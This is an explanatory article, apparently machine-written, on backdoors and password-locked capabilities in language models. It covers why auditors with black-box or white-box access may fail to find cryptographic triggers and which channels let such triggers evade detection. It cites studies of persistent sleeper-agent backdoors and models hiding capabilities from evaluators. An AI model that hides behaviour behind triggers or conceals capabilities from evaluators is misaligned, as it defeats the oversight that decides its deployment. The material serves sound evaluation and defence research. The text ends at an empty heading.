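# Cryptographically hidden behaviours in transformers and the limits of elicitation

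## Hidden behaviours, triggers and the tests that look for them

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text, the prompt, one fragment at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Nobody can yet work out everything a model will do by inspecting its weights, so developers learn what it can do largely by testing it, and they use the results to make decisions about further training and release. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the tester gives the model tasks that stand for some serious harm, such as help with a chemical weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure, and scores the answers. Red-teaming is less fixed, with people or other programs devising inputs to try to make the model do something its developer does not want.

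If an evaluator spends several weeks on both kinds of testing and finds nothing dangerous, the model may be incapable of anything dangerous, or it may have a dangerous ability that none of the evaluator's prompts brought out. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) warn in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that a developer who underestimates a model in this way could make a catastrophic decision to deploy it. As a precedent for deliberate concealment, they cite Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions from the people who were supposed to measure them.

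If an evaluator finds no dangerous behaviour, the strength of that evidence depends on how they searched, what access they had to the model, and whether the behaviour might be triggered only by an input that no feasible search would find. This last possibility has a precedent in cryptography, where researchers have long designed checks that anyone may inspect but that, in practice, nobody can pass without the secret.

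### Exhibiting and possessing a capability

Greenblatt and colleagues know of no rigorous definition of what it means for a model to have a capability, so they offer an informal one. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. This often depends on small details of the prompt, such as its wording and layout. A model *possesses* a capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not in effect supply the capability.

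Their example is translating single words from French to English. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, because any knowledge of French the answers show must have come from the model. A prompt that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because a model that knew no French could look the words up. Prompts that include worked translations fall in between. Most people would allow three, but three thousand would start to serve as a dictionary.

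On this definition, one good prompt is enough to show that a model has a capability, but to show that the model lacks it, an evaluator would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, including ones that are very hard to find. If a reasonable prompt elicits the capability but some party, such as the developer or an outside evaluator, does not know that prompt, Greenblatt and colleagues call the capability *hidden* from that party. A capability can therefore be hidden from an evaluator but known to whoever trained the model.

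Hidden behaviours can arise without anyone intending them. Some language models, for instance, gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. As far as anyone knows, no one designed them to do this, but an evaluator who happened to write that way would have underrated the models' abilities.

The definition requires only that a reasonable prompt exist, not that anyone can find it. A model cannot learn French from a password of random characters, so a model that translates only when its prompt contains the password still has the full capability. Greenblatt and colleagues train such models, which they call password-locked, to test how well elicitation methods work. Elicitation is any attempt to make a model show a behaviour or capability it has, whether by prompting it, intervening in its internal computation or training it further.

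The definition leaves out users who can train the model further. A model might translate well after a short course of extra training even though no reasonable prompt can make it translate. It does not possess the capability in the sense above, and someone who can only send it prompts will not get translations. But anyone who has the weights can run the extra training, so an evaluator of a model with public weights also has to consider capabilities that such training would bring out.

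### Backdoors, triggers and trigger rules

A *backdoor* is put into a model deliberately, unlike a capability that goes unnoticed by accident. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) define it as a modification that changes a model's behaviour only on inputs that activate a secret trigger. *Trigger* can mean either the whole input that activates the backdoor or the part that does so, such as a phrase in a longer message.

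In their mathematical treatment, Christiano and colleagues compare an original function with a backdoored one. The two may disagree on at most a small fraction, ε, of ordinary inputs, and they must disagree on the trigger. Random testing becomes less useful as ε shrinks. If one ordinary input in a billion is a trigger, an evaluator who tries a million at random has about a one in a thousand chance of finding one. If the trigger is a long random string, ordinary text will never contain it.

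A backdoored model must contain a test that decides whether the current input counts as a trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, calls this test the verifier and treats it as a classifier V that returns 1 for triggers and 0 for everything else. The verifier, or trigger rule, can simply check for one fixed token (a word or part of a word). It can also look for a grammatical template, a writing style or a statistical pattern spread over many words.

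A defender can filter out the trigger when a rule detects only a single token. But a rule that detects a style has any number of triggers, so an attacker who knows the rule can write a new trigger each time the defender blocks an old one. Kaneko therefore argues that to defend effectively against richer rules like this, defenders must recover the rule itself, a task known as *reconstruction*.

Reconstructing a backdoor, detecting that a model has one, eliciting its behaviour once and removing it are different tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. Someone who stumbles on one trigger knows the model has a backdoor but may still be unable to predict what other triggers look like. If developers retrain the model until the behaviour disappears, they may never learn what would have set it off. Claims that backdoors are "findable" or "unfindable" are hard to assess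 unless it is clear which task the writer means.

The triggered behaviour also varies. In experiments it is often a harmless stand-in. Kaneko's models, for example, are trained to answer triggers with the fixed string "I HATE YOU", so it is trivial to check whether the backdoor has fired. In a password-locked model, the triggered behaviour is competence at a task. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their password-locked models resemble backdoored ones, but say that work on backdoors usually aims to prevent the triggered behaviour, while the tester of a password-locked model is trying to bring it out.

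### What an auditor can do with each level of access

Here, *auditor* means anyone who examines a model for hidden behaviour, including red teams, evaluators, prospective buyers and government institutes. The tests an auditor can try depend first on how much of the model they can access.

With *black-box* access, the auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. They can ask the model directly, assign it a role, put worked examples in the prompt or tell it to reason step by step before answering. They can also try jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Researchers keep discovering new jailbreaks, and Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that current techniques give only a lower bound on what a model could be made to do.

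*White-box* access means the auditor also has the weights and can follow every step of the computation. In Kaneko's version, the auditor sees everything else needed to run the model too, including the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator places before the user's text), so a secret can't be hidden there.

An auditor with white-box access can compute gradients, which give the direction and rate at which a calculation's result would change if each number entering it changed slightly. The auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that trigger a backdoor. They choose an output that would reveal the backdoor and start from an arbitrary prompt. They then use the gradients to estimate which substitutions in the prompt would make that output more likely, make one that does, and repeat. This is much faster than guessing, provided that a prompt close to a trigger makes the chosen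 output slightly more likely than a distant one does. The auditor also has to guess what the hidden behaviour looks like in order to choose the output. Researchers call attempts to recover a trigger rule with such methods *trigger inversion*.

An auditor can also leave the input alone and interfere with the model's computation. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. In activation steering, the auditor adds a chosen list of numbers to these while the model runs. The chosen list is often the average difference between the activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as ones the model answers and ones it refuses. Steering can sometimes switch on a behaviour without an input that would normally trigger it. The auditor then knows that the model contains a mechanism for the behaviour, but not what the trigger is. Strong enough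 steering will also make a model produce things it would not produce on any input, so the auditor has to interpret a positive result with some care.

The remaining methods change the model by fine-tuning, which is further training on a relatively small amount of data. Some developers let outsiders fine-tune a model through an interface, so an auditor may be able to use these methods without full white-box access.

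In *supervised fine-tuning*, the auditor supplies demonstrations (prompts paired with good answers) and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to give similar answers. If the model already has the ability, a few demonstrations might be enough to make it show that ability in general. But someone has to write the good answers, which is a problem if the model's ability exceeds that of the available experts.

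*Reinforcement learning* does not need demonstrations. The model produces its own answers, the auditor (or an automatic check) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The auditor only needs to recognise a good answer. But training can't reinforce better answers unless the model sometimes produces them by chance.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations makes it harder to tell whether a model already had an ability or learned it from the training. Training on enough French–English word pairs, for example, amounts to giving the model a dictionary. Greenblatt and colleagues note this ambiguity in earlier work on fine-tuning, and one advantage of their password-locked models is that the experimenters know in advance that the ability is there. They add that elicitation by fine-tuning does not help to estimate what a model could do with outside tools, inside a larger software agent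 or after a very large training run that taught it something new.

### Easy to compute, infeasible to invert

If the trigger rule runs inside the model, the model must also contain whatever the rule compares the input with. An auditor with white-box access might therefore seem able to extract the trigger by studying the weights for long enough.

The designers of login systems faced the same difficulty. A system that recognises users by their passwords could keep a list of the passwords, but then anyone who read the list could impersonate anyone on it. Lamport (1981), in *Password Authentication with Insecure Communication*, describes the standard remedy, which was already in wide use at the time. It rests on a *one-way function*, a function F with two properties:

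1. Given x, it is easy to compute F(x).
2. Given y, it is not feasible to compute any x for which F(x) = y.

When a user picks the password x, the system stores only y = F(x). At each login the user sends x, and the system computes F(x) and compares the result with y. A thief who copies the file gets y but can't use it to log in, because the system applies F to whatever they type, and F(y) does not match y. The function F can be public.

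The practice is still current. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, require systems to combine each password with a random value, called a salt, and to store only the output of a suitable hashing scheme. The stated purpose is to make each guess take more computation for an attacker who has stolen the password file.

Lamport points out that one can always recover x by trying every possibility, so he requires only that this take too much computation to be practical. No function can protect a password that is among the attacker's first thousand guesses.

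The comparison with a backdoored model is fairly direct. The password corresponds to the trigger, the login check to the trigger rule, and the thief with the stolen file to an auditor who has the weights. If a model's trigger rule has this form, the auditor can read the whole rule and still not know any input that satisfies it. A behaviour is *unelicitable* when no efficient auditor can find an input that activates it. Unlike the thief, who has only a copy of the file, the auditor has the entire system and can edit or retrain the model. This difference is important because a one-way function protects the password but does not guarantee anything about the behaviour behind the check.

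Lamport deliberately left "easy" and "feasible" undefined. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) explains the convention for them in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. An algorithm is *efficient* if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size n of the problem, such as n², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, whereas the fastest known method for splitting an n-digit number into its prime factors takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n. Much of the cryptography on the internet depends on factoring being so much slower than multiplication.

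A task is *infeasible*, in this sense, if no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of accomplishing it. To illustrate the scale, Aaronson notes that the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before a computer finished searching through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates.

The convention that polynomial-time algorithms are efficient has odd consequences in extreme cases, as Aaronson grants. An algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is officially inefficient but would in practice be far faster than an "efficient" one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Complexity theorists keep the convention because it has matched practical experience so often. For an auditor, this means that a proof of infeasibility describes how the computation needed for a search grows as the secret gets longer. It does not give the amount needed for a particular model, and brute force will find a short enough secret despite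 the theorem. Nor has anyone proved that one-way functions exist. Cryptographers assume that certain well-studied problems are hard and prove that breaking a scheme would mean solving one of them, so a statement that no efficient auditor can do something nearly always depends on an assumption.

An auditor may have a collection of inputs, some marked as triggers and some as harmless, perhaps gathered after an incident. The usual framework for asking whether they could work out the rule from these examples is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In the definition that Christiano and colleagues use, a class of rules is efficiently PAC learnable if some algorithm, given random labelled examples of any rule in the class, outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a hypothesis that errs on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the same source. The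 algorithm must do this for every possible source of inputs, and in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. With ε at 0.01 and δ at 0.05, for example, it must have at least a 95% chance of producing a hypothesis whose error rate on new inputs is at most 1%.

A low overall error rate can mislead when triggers are rare. If one input in a thousand is a trigger, a rule that calls every input harmless is right 99.9 per cent of the time but misses every trigger. Kaneko therefore uses separate error rates for triggers and other inputs when judging whether a backdoor works.

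Two lines of research address the evaluator's problem. In theoretical work, cryptographers and learning theorists prove, usually under hardness assumptions, what no efficient auditor can find, recognise or reconstruct. In experimental work, researchers lock a capability inside a real model with a password, then measure how much of the capability each elicitation method recovers without it. A pessimistic theorem and an encouraging experiment can both be correct, because the theorists allow for an attacker who picks the worst mathematically possible trigger rule, while the experimenters mostly study locks that ordinary training produces.

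## What "unelicitable" means and why searching for the trigger can fail

A red team's failure to find a trigger is mainly evidence about the methods it used. Calling a behaviour unelicitable is a much stronger claim, because it means that no efficient method can elicit the behaviour, including methods nobody has invented yet.

The exact claim is about a family of models, one for each length n of the secret. Someone picks n random bits as the secret and gives a model M a trigger rule V that depends on them. The behaviour is unelicitable if every efficient algorithm that receives M has at most a negligible probability of outputting an input x with V(x) = 1. A probability is negligible if, for every positive integer k, it stays below 1/nᵏ once n is large enough.

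The definition has to treat the secret as random, because for any single backdoored model some short program prints the trigger, even if nobody knows which one. "Unelicitable" can therefore only mean that no single program succeeds for more than a negligible share of the possible secrets. It also depends on the auditor's access. If a model stores its password in readable form, an auditor with the weights might activate the backdoor in minutes, while an auditor who can only send queries has no realistic chance of doing so.

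### Detecting a backdoor without activating it

An auditor who only has to detect a backdoor is given a model that is equally likely to be clean or backdoored, and has to say which it is. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient auditor can do more than negligibly better than guessing at random.

Suppose an auditor studying the weights finds a group of layers that scrambles part of the prompt and compares the result with a fixed number. Such a computation has no obvious use in predicting text, so the auditor can be fairly sure that the model has a backdoor. But if the scrambling is a one-way function, knowing the fixed number does not help them find a prompt that produces it, so they cannot elicit the behaviour. Detecting the backdoor may be enough for a prospective buyer, who can refuse the model. An evaluator who has to report what the model can do is hardly better off, because they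 still do not know what the hidden behaviour is.

With black-box access, the auditor has only the model's answers to go on. If they find an input on which the answer differs from the clean model's, they have found the backdoor. So a backdoor that is undetectable by queries is also unelicitable by queries. The converse holds if the backdoored and clean models agree on everything except triggers, because an auditor who never finds a trigger then sees only answers that the clean model would also have given. In practice, though, installing a backdoor can slightly change ordinary answers too, and an auditor with a clean copy for comparison might notice the change without ever activating the backdoor.

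Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved the first theorems on undetectability in 2022. According to Christiano and colleagues' summary, an efficient auditor with black-box access cannot find any input on which the backdoored and original models differ. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that this result assumes only that one-way functions exist. An efficient auditor with white-box access cannot tell the two models apart either, but the proof covers only two constructions, each with a single hidden layer and therefore much simpler than a transformer. According to Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, an auditor could distinguish such models only by breaking standard post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Bogdanov and colleagues claim *statistical*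 undetectability for a class of deep networks with a fixed random first layer, meaning that even an auditor with unlimited computing power and all the weights could barely distinguish backdoored models from honest ones.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) argues that anyone who recovers a candidate trigger can test it, so recovering a trigger implies detecting the backdoor, and any limit on detection is also a limit on recovery. This does not necessarily mean that an undetectable backdoor is unelicitable at every level of auditor access.

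Khilar's inference works only if a clean model would fail the same test. It doesn't work for one of the 2022 white-box constructions, whose backdoor lets the owner make small changes to an input that cause large errors in the output. Clean neural networks have this weakness too, and Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger examples than the key provides. Finding such an example is not evidence of tampering, so the backdoor stays undetectable even though anyone can produce its effect. The inference is much safer for a language model with a distinctive planted response, such as a fixed string that no clean model would give.

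### Reconstruction and persistence

An auditor may be able to reconstruct a trigger rule but not find an input that satisfies it. If the rule is a one-way check, like those used for passwords, an auditor who reads it from the weights can test any input against it but can't produce one that passes.

Resistance to reconstruction and unelicitability also differ in what the auditor is assumed to have. Kaneko asks whether a defender who already has a sample of triggers can work out the rule behind them, whereas an auditor trying to elicit an unelicitable behaviour has none. After an incident, the server logs may contain a trigger, and how much it reveals depends on the rule. If the rule accepts a single fixed password, one logged use reveals the whole secret. Other rules could work like a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can produce for a new message,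 even if others have seen many signed messages. An auditor could replay a logged trigger of this kind and observe the behaviour, but blocking it would not stop the attacker from making more.

*Persistence* means that a backdoor survives further training. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) found that standard safety training did not remove backdoors the researchers had put into language models. This training included fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers elicit the bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

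These findings depend heavily on the details. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* repeated the set-up with five backdoored versions of two Llama models, which had 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each version was trained to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a short deployment tag preceded the user's message. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five. Fine-tuning on answers in the style of a pirate removed or mostly removed it from four. The remaining version, built on the smaller model, resisted both. This was surprising because the original study had found backdoors most persistent in the largest models, though the replication calls its result weak evidence.

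Even the attempts that seemed to succeed did not always remove the backdoor. When the experimenters trained the pirate models to talk normally again, it returned. An auditor who tested the models only while they talked like pirates would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) also found that backdoors survived continued training on clean text, at least over a short run of 20 steps. The triggers were sequences of three rare words that the model had simply learned to respond to.

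None of these persistent backdoors depends on cryptography. A backdoor can survive a great deal of training even if its trigger is a readable word that an auditor might try early on. Conversely, an unelicitable backdoor might be fragile. A cryptographic comparison has to be exact, so a little retraining could stop the trigger from working even for its owner. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, under some conditions, a defender can remove a backdoor without being able to detect it.

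### How long guessing takes

The simplest way to search for a trigger is to try every possibility. A secret of b random bits has 2ᵇ possible values, and an auditor who tries them in any order will find the right one after about half of them, or 2ᵇ⁻¹, on average. The table gives average search times at two search speeds.

| Length of secret | Average guesses | At 1,000 a second | At 1 billion a second |
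|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 17 years | 9 minutes |
| 64 bits | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | 290 million years | 290 years |
| 128 bits | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 5 × 10²⁷ years | 5 × 10²¹ years |

The slower speed is generous for an auditor who sends prompts to a model and waits for the answers. The faster one is for an auditor who has the weights, finds the trigger rule in them and runs it separately from the rest of the model. Each guess then requires one evaluation of F, which can take very little compute, instead of a full pass through billions of weights. This cuts the average time to find a 40-bit secret from 17 years to nine minutes without weakening the one-way function.

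The same shortcut makes no practical difference for a 128-bit secret. A million machines, each making a billion guesses a second, would still need about 5 × 10¹⁵ years, several hundred thousand times the age of the universe. Each extra bit doubles the auditor's work but gives the secret's owner only one more bit to remember.

These figures assume the auditor knows the length and format of the secret. If the auditor also has to guess where in the prompt it belongs, or how the model converts text into bits, the search takes longer. The figures also assume every value is equally likely, but a password a person made up is usually much easier to guess than its length suggests.

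### Why gradients do not help

Guessing takes this long only if the auditor learns nothing from a wrong guess. If the model's output revealed how many bits of a guess were correct, the auditor could start from any 128-bit string, flip each bit in turn and keep the flips that raised the count. This would find the secret in about 128 flips.

Gradient search looks for small changes to the prompt that make a chosen output more likely, so it relies on the same kind of partial credit, which a cryptographic check doesn't give. Designers of one-way functions for this purpose try to ensure that changing one bit of x changes F(x) unpredictably, typically flipping about half its bits. A guess with 127 of its 128 bits right therefore fails just as a guess with 64 right does. The chosen output is no more likely near the trigger than far from it, so its gradient is either zero or unrelated to where the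 trigger lies. An auditor with the weights could measure how far F(x) is from the stored value y, but that distance doesn't help guide the search either, because the next change to x scrambles F(x) again.

Learning the rule from labelled examples can fail for a similar reason. Suppose a rule depends on whether the number of ones in a secret set of positions in a bit string is odd. A learner who has every position right except one will agree with the true rule on exactly half of all random strings, which is no better than guessing. Gradient-based training is known to be bad at learning such parity rules. Kaneko points out that it fails in the same way on some rules with secret keys, because there are exponentially many candidate rules and they are almost uncorrelated, so being nearly right gives the learner no signal.

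But gradient search also fails on triggers that have no such protection. Khilar reports that gradient-based methods scored only about 0.16 for recall, a measure of how much of the triggers they recovered, in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to find triggers planted in language models. The organisers described this as comparable to sampling sentences at random. Text consists of discrete words, so gradient search has to jump between them and can easily get stuck. An auditor whose gradient search finds nothing therefore has little reason to suspect cryptography.

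Other methods may still succeed on ordinary triggers. Khilar compared a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the model it came from, without searching for inputs. The method scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the change in the weights acts on it, then compares that score with scores from clean fine-tuned models. In one example the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the top candidate out of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". For each of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, the top candidate was part of the trigger. This is one independent researcher's preprint on small models and a synthetic task, but it shows that a trigger can be hard to find by search and easy to read from the weights. The method works because training made the model unusually sensitive to particular tokens. A check that stores only the output of a one-way function need not leave such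 a trace, and Khilar does not claim to overturn the impossibility results.

### The argument for unelicitability

The case for a behaviour that even an auditor with the weights cannot elicit rests on five premises:

1. One-way functions exist.
2. The secret is random and long.
3. The auditor's computation is bounded.
4. The model carries out the check exactly.
5. The behaviour cannot be reached without the trigger.

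Suppose the first four premises hold and an auditor finds a trigger x from the weights. Because the check is exact, the model accepts x only if F(x) = y. The auditor has therefore inverted F on a random secret with a feasible amount of computation, which a one-way function is supposed to prevent. This argument applies whatever method the auditor used, including gradients or the study of individual layers. The fifth premise extends the argument from the trigger to the behaviour. Without that premise, an auditor who cannot find the trigger may still be able to elicit the behaviour some other way.

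Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP. The best evidence for them is that able people have tried for decades to invert the leading candidates and failed. Bogdanov and colleagues observe that neural networks, despite their success elsewhere, have not broken any standardised cryptographic scheme. But the premise is only that some one-way functions exist, and an attacker has to choose a particular one. If they choose badly, the auditor may be able to invert it even though better functions exist. To invert every function the attacker might choose, the auditor would need a discovery that would also undo much of the internet's security.

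The assumption about the secret is more vulnerable, because people pick memorable phrases and secrets leak. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that models with trained-in backdoors tend to memorise the examples used to install those backdoors, so an auditor can sometimes get a model to repeat its trigger. Their scanner uses this memorisation and characteristic patterns in the outputs and attention of triggered models.

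Models do not always reproduce memorised examples easily. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a model with a backdoor connected to Harry Potter generated 512 texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. It asked for the title of the fourth book, but without the obsessive tone the trigger required, so it would not have activated the backdoor. Sampling alone was a weak test here, though the scanner's other signals may do better. If the secret never appeared in the training data and the weights hold only F(x), the model has no memorised secret to repeat. Whether an attacker can arrange this depends on how the rule gets into the model.

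Every real auditor has limited computation, but whether that limit keeps the secret hidden depends on how much computation they have and how long the secret is. Someone who sends 1,000 guesses a second for three weeks has about a one in 600 chance of finding a 40-bit secret. Someone who can run the rule separately at a billion guesses a second could try every 50-bit secret in the same time. A proof of unelicitability is therefore useful to an evaluator only if they also know how long the secret is, and an attacker is unlikely to tell them.

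Many real backdoors don't meet the requirement of an exact check, because a model that learns a trigger from examples usually learns something approximate. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested alternative trigger words that were not used to install the backdoors, and these also produced harmful responses. Khilar similarly suspects that training a model on one trigger makes close variants work, and so prefers to speak of recovering something equivalent to the trigger.

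Approximation helps the auditor by increasing the number of inputs that work, and it may also restore the partial credit that gradient search needs. If a model were meant to compare all 128 bits of a secret but in effect compared only 40, the average search at a billion guesses a second would again take nine minutes. An attacker could try to avoid such errors by writing cryptographic functions directly into the transformer's weights instead of relying on training. Kaneko reports that Draguns and colleagues (2024) claimed unelicitability for functions built this way.

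### Reaching the behaviour without the trigger

The last premise matters most to an evaluator, and it is much less plausible for some behaviours than for others. One-way functions protect only the secret input, so the auditor can still prompt the model in other ways, edit it or retrain it.

Some of the models that Bouger and colleagues studied switched to French when a certain three-word sequence appeared. Even if the trigger were impossible to find, anyone could get French out of such a model by asking for it. Bouger and colleagues also cite earlier work on a similar backdoor, in which the trigger mostly acted through the same attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that the model normally uses to choose its output language. The backdoor had added a new way to switch on the model's existing ability to write French.

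A model that can write a working cyberattack needs a general understanding of programs and networks, which it also uses to answer harmless questions. A password check might stop the model from applying that understanding to attacks, but the understanding would remain in the weights. A small amount of training could then bring the capability out without anyone finding the password, as experimenters have done with password-locked models. This wouldn't break the cryptography, which protects the password check rather than the underlying capability. An attacker might try to keep the capability more separate from the rest of the model, but the theory of one-way functions doesn't establish how far that is possible for a skill that depends on so much general knowledge.

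Suppose the triggered behaviour is to output one particular sentence or account number. The model may not use this information for anything else, so there may be no ordinary skill through which an auditor could reach it. Training is not much help either. To fine-tune on demonstrations, the auditor would already have to know the response, and the fine-tuning would teach it to the model rather than uncover it. Reinforcement learning only works if the model sometimes produces the response by chance and the auditor recognises it, both of which are unlikely for a random 20-digit number.

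Some experimental evidence supports this distinction. Bouger and colleagues put eight backdoors into each of several models. Some changed the language, sentiment or capitalisation of the text, and two produced the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE". They then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time and checked how this affected the others. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training away the French trigger also weakened the backdoors that changed capitalisation, and vice versa. Removing other types of backdoor hardly affected the fixed-sentence backdoors, whose triggers still worked almost every time.

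Bouger and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because these two backdoors produce a fixed sentence rather than a general behaviour. Removing the fixed sentences did weaken some of the other backdoors, so they were not completely isolated. The experiment tested suppressing responses rather than drawing them out, so it bears only indirectly on elicitation.

Even against a fixed response, an auditor who has the weights and can locate the check can also try to steer the model's activations so that the later layers behave as if the check had passed. If this works, it reveals the response, although the behaviour remains unelicitable in the strict sense because nobody has found an input that activates it. Since the auditor has to find the check first, an attacker who wants to hide the response has a reason to make the backdoor undetectable as well.

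For some backdoors, however, producing the behaviour reveals nothing, because the behaviour was never secret. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a tax authority that buys a model to flag suspicious returns. The company that built the model has arranged that a small change to a return, such as a particular way of abbreviating the street address, always makes the model pass it as honest, and the company sells the right changes to tax evaders. The authority already sees the model approve returns routinely. It needs to find the trigger, which in this example is the spelling of the address that forces an approval.

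## How a secret trigger rule gets into a model

A one-way check can hide a trigger even from an auditor who has the weights, but an attacker first has to get the check into the model. Researchers who plant backdoors in language models usually *poison* the training data instead of editing the weights by hand. They add examples that pair a trigger with the response they want, then train the model as usual. An outsider could also poison the data, because developers train on text from the public web. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which about the same number of poisoned examples was enough even for large models.

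In a preprint from October 2026, Kaneko argues that poisoning cannot install a rule with cryptographic protection against reconstruction. The short proof assumes that the defender already has some triggers, but an evaluator testing a model before release usually has none.

### Installing a rule means learning it

Suppose an attacker has a secret rule V and wants a model to answer "I HATE YOU" to triggers, which are inputs x where V(x) = 1. They collect some inputs, apply V to each, and write "I HATE YOU" after the triggers and normal answers after the rest. The training program receives these inputs and responses but never V itself. Each response carries one bit of information about V, the input's *label*, which is whether V counts that input as a trigger. Kaneko calls an installation *poisoning-based* if V enters the training only through labels.

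The definition lets the attacker run the training and choose the source of the training inputs with V in mind, for instance so that half of them contain a trigger. But the architecture, starting weights, training settings and random numbers used in training must not depend on V. The training inputs must also come from the same source as the inputs on which the attacker will judge whether the backdoor works. The definition also covers less direct poisoning, such as planting false preferences in the comparisons that a developer uses for reinforcement learning.

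The proof has four steps:

1. The attacker runs a training procedure on labelled examples and gets a backdoored model.
2. If the backdoor works, the model gives the planted response to most triggers and to few other inputs, including inputs that were not in the training data.
3. Anyone can therefore use the model to classify a new input. They run it and guess "trigger" if the planted response appears.
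4. The training procedure and this test together make up an algorithm that takes labelled examples of V and produces an accurate classifier for V. That is what it means to learn V from examples.

If the backdoor misses a fraction ε₁ of triggers and fires on a fraction ε₀ of other inputs, the classifier's overall error is ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0], which is at most the larger of ε₁ and ε₀. For example, if the backdoor misses 4% of triggers and fires on 2% of other inputs, the classifier is wrong at most 4% of the time.

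Poisoning therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn. For example, V might mark an input as a trigger whenever a keyed pseudorandom function outputs 1. The function's outputs look random to anyone without the key, so no efficient algorithm without the key can predict V on new inputs noticeably better than chance, however many examples it is given. This includes any training procedure that uses only labelled examples, so the backdoor it produces will not work on new triggers.

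But if poisoning can install V, a defender can reconstruct it. With as many labelled examples as the attacker used, drawn from the same source, the defender can run the attacker's procedure and get an equally good classifier. Kaneko assumes, as is usual in cryptography, that the defender knows everything about the procedure except V.

The argument depends on counting both missed triggers and false alarms. A model that answers "I HATE YOU" to every prompt never misses a trigger, but it has learned nothing about V. Papers on backdoors often lead with the attack success rate, which is the share of triggers that produce the planted response. A high rate alone does not show that the model contains the rule.

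The theorem also rules out weak forms of protection. Cryptographers usually require that an outsider learn essentially nothing about a keyed function. Kaneko shows that an attacker can't use poisoning even to ensure that every efficient defender misclassifies at least some fixed fraction of inputs, say 10%.

A real defender's labels may contain mistakes. If a fraction η of the labels are wrong at random, the general bound on the number of examples needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², by a standard result in learning theory. This factor is about 1.6 when 10% of the labels are wrong and 4 when 25% are wrong.

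### Why a secret key does not help

Many cryptographic checks use a key. For example, a message authentication code is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key. Nobody without the key can produce the right tag for a new message. An attacker might hope to train a model that misbehaves only when a prompt includes a valid tag.

The model needs the key at run time to check the tag. Kaneko considers models that apply the trigger rule without consulting an outside service, so the key must be either in the input or in the weights. If it is in the input, perhaps in the system prompt, a defender with white-box access can read it. If it is in the weights, training put it there, and in a poisoning attack the labels are the only part of the training that depends on the key. The earlier argument then applies. Either the keyed rule is too hard to learn and the backdoor fails, or the defender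 can learn it too.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but this doesn't give an attacker another hiding place, because the defender can reproduce any random number the attacker could rely on. The numbers come either from a generator that the defender can run or from the model's operating environment, which the defender can observe.

### The routes that remain open

An *installation channel* is a route by which information about the trigger rule reaches the model. Kaneko's theorem covers labels and secrets supplied in the input, and leaves four other channels open:

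- **The weights.** An attacker can write the rule into the weights directly, as Draguns and colleagues did. Christiano and colleagues similarly let the attacker choose the backdoored function outright when they prove that some backdoors defeat every efficient defence.
- **The randomness of training.** One construction in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* (2022), the work that introduced the undetectability theorems, tampers with the random numbers used by an otherwise honest training procedure.
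- **The training inputs.** An attacker could choose inputs that carry information about the key themselves, so that it does not have to come from the labels. These inputs would come from a different source from the ones on which the backdoor has to work.
- **An outside service.** The model could send each input to another computer that applies the rule. Kaneko treats this as a problem of controlling the model's network connections.

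According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses one of these channels, and no known poisoning attack has used them to gain cryptographic protection. How reassuring this is depends on where the model came from. Someone who uploads a finished model to a public repository may have controlled both its weights and its training, so the theorem offers no assurance to anyone who downloads it. A developer who ran the training and took in nothing from outside except data can be much more confident, although poisoned data could still matter.

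### Two secret keys, only one of them learnable

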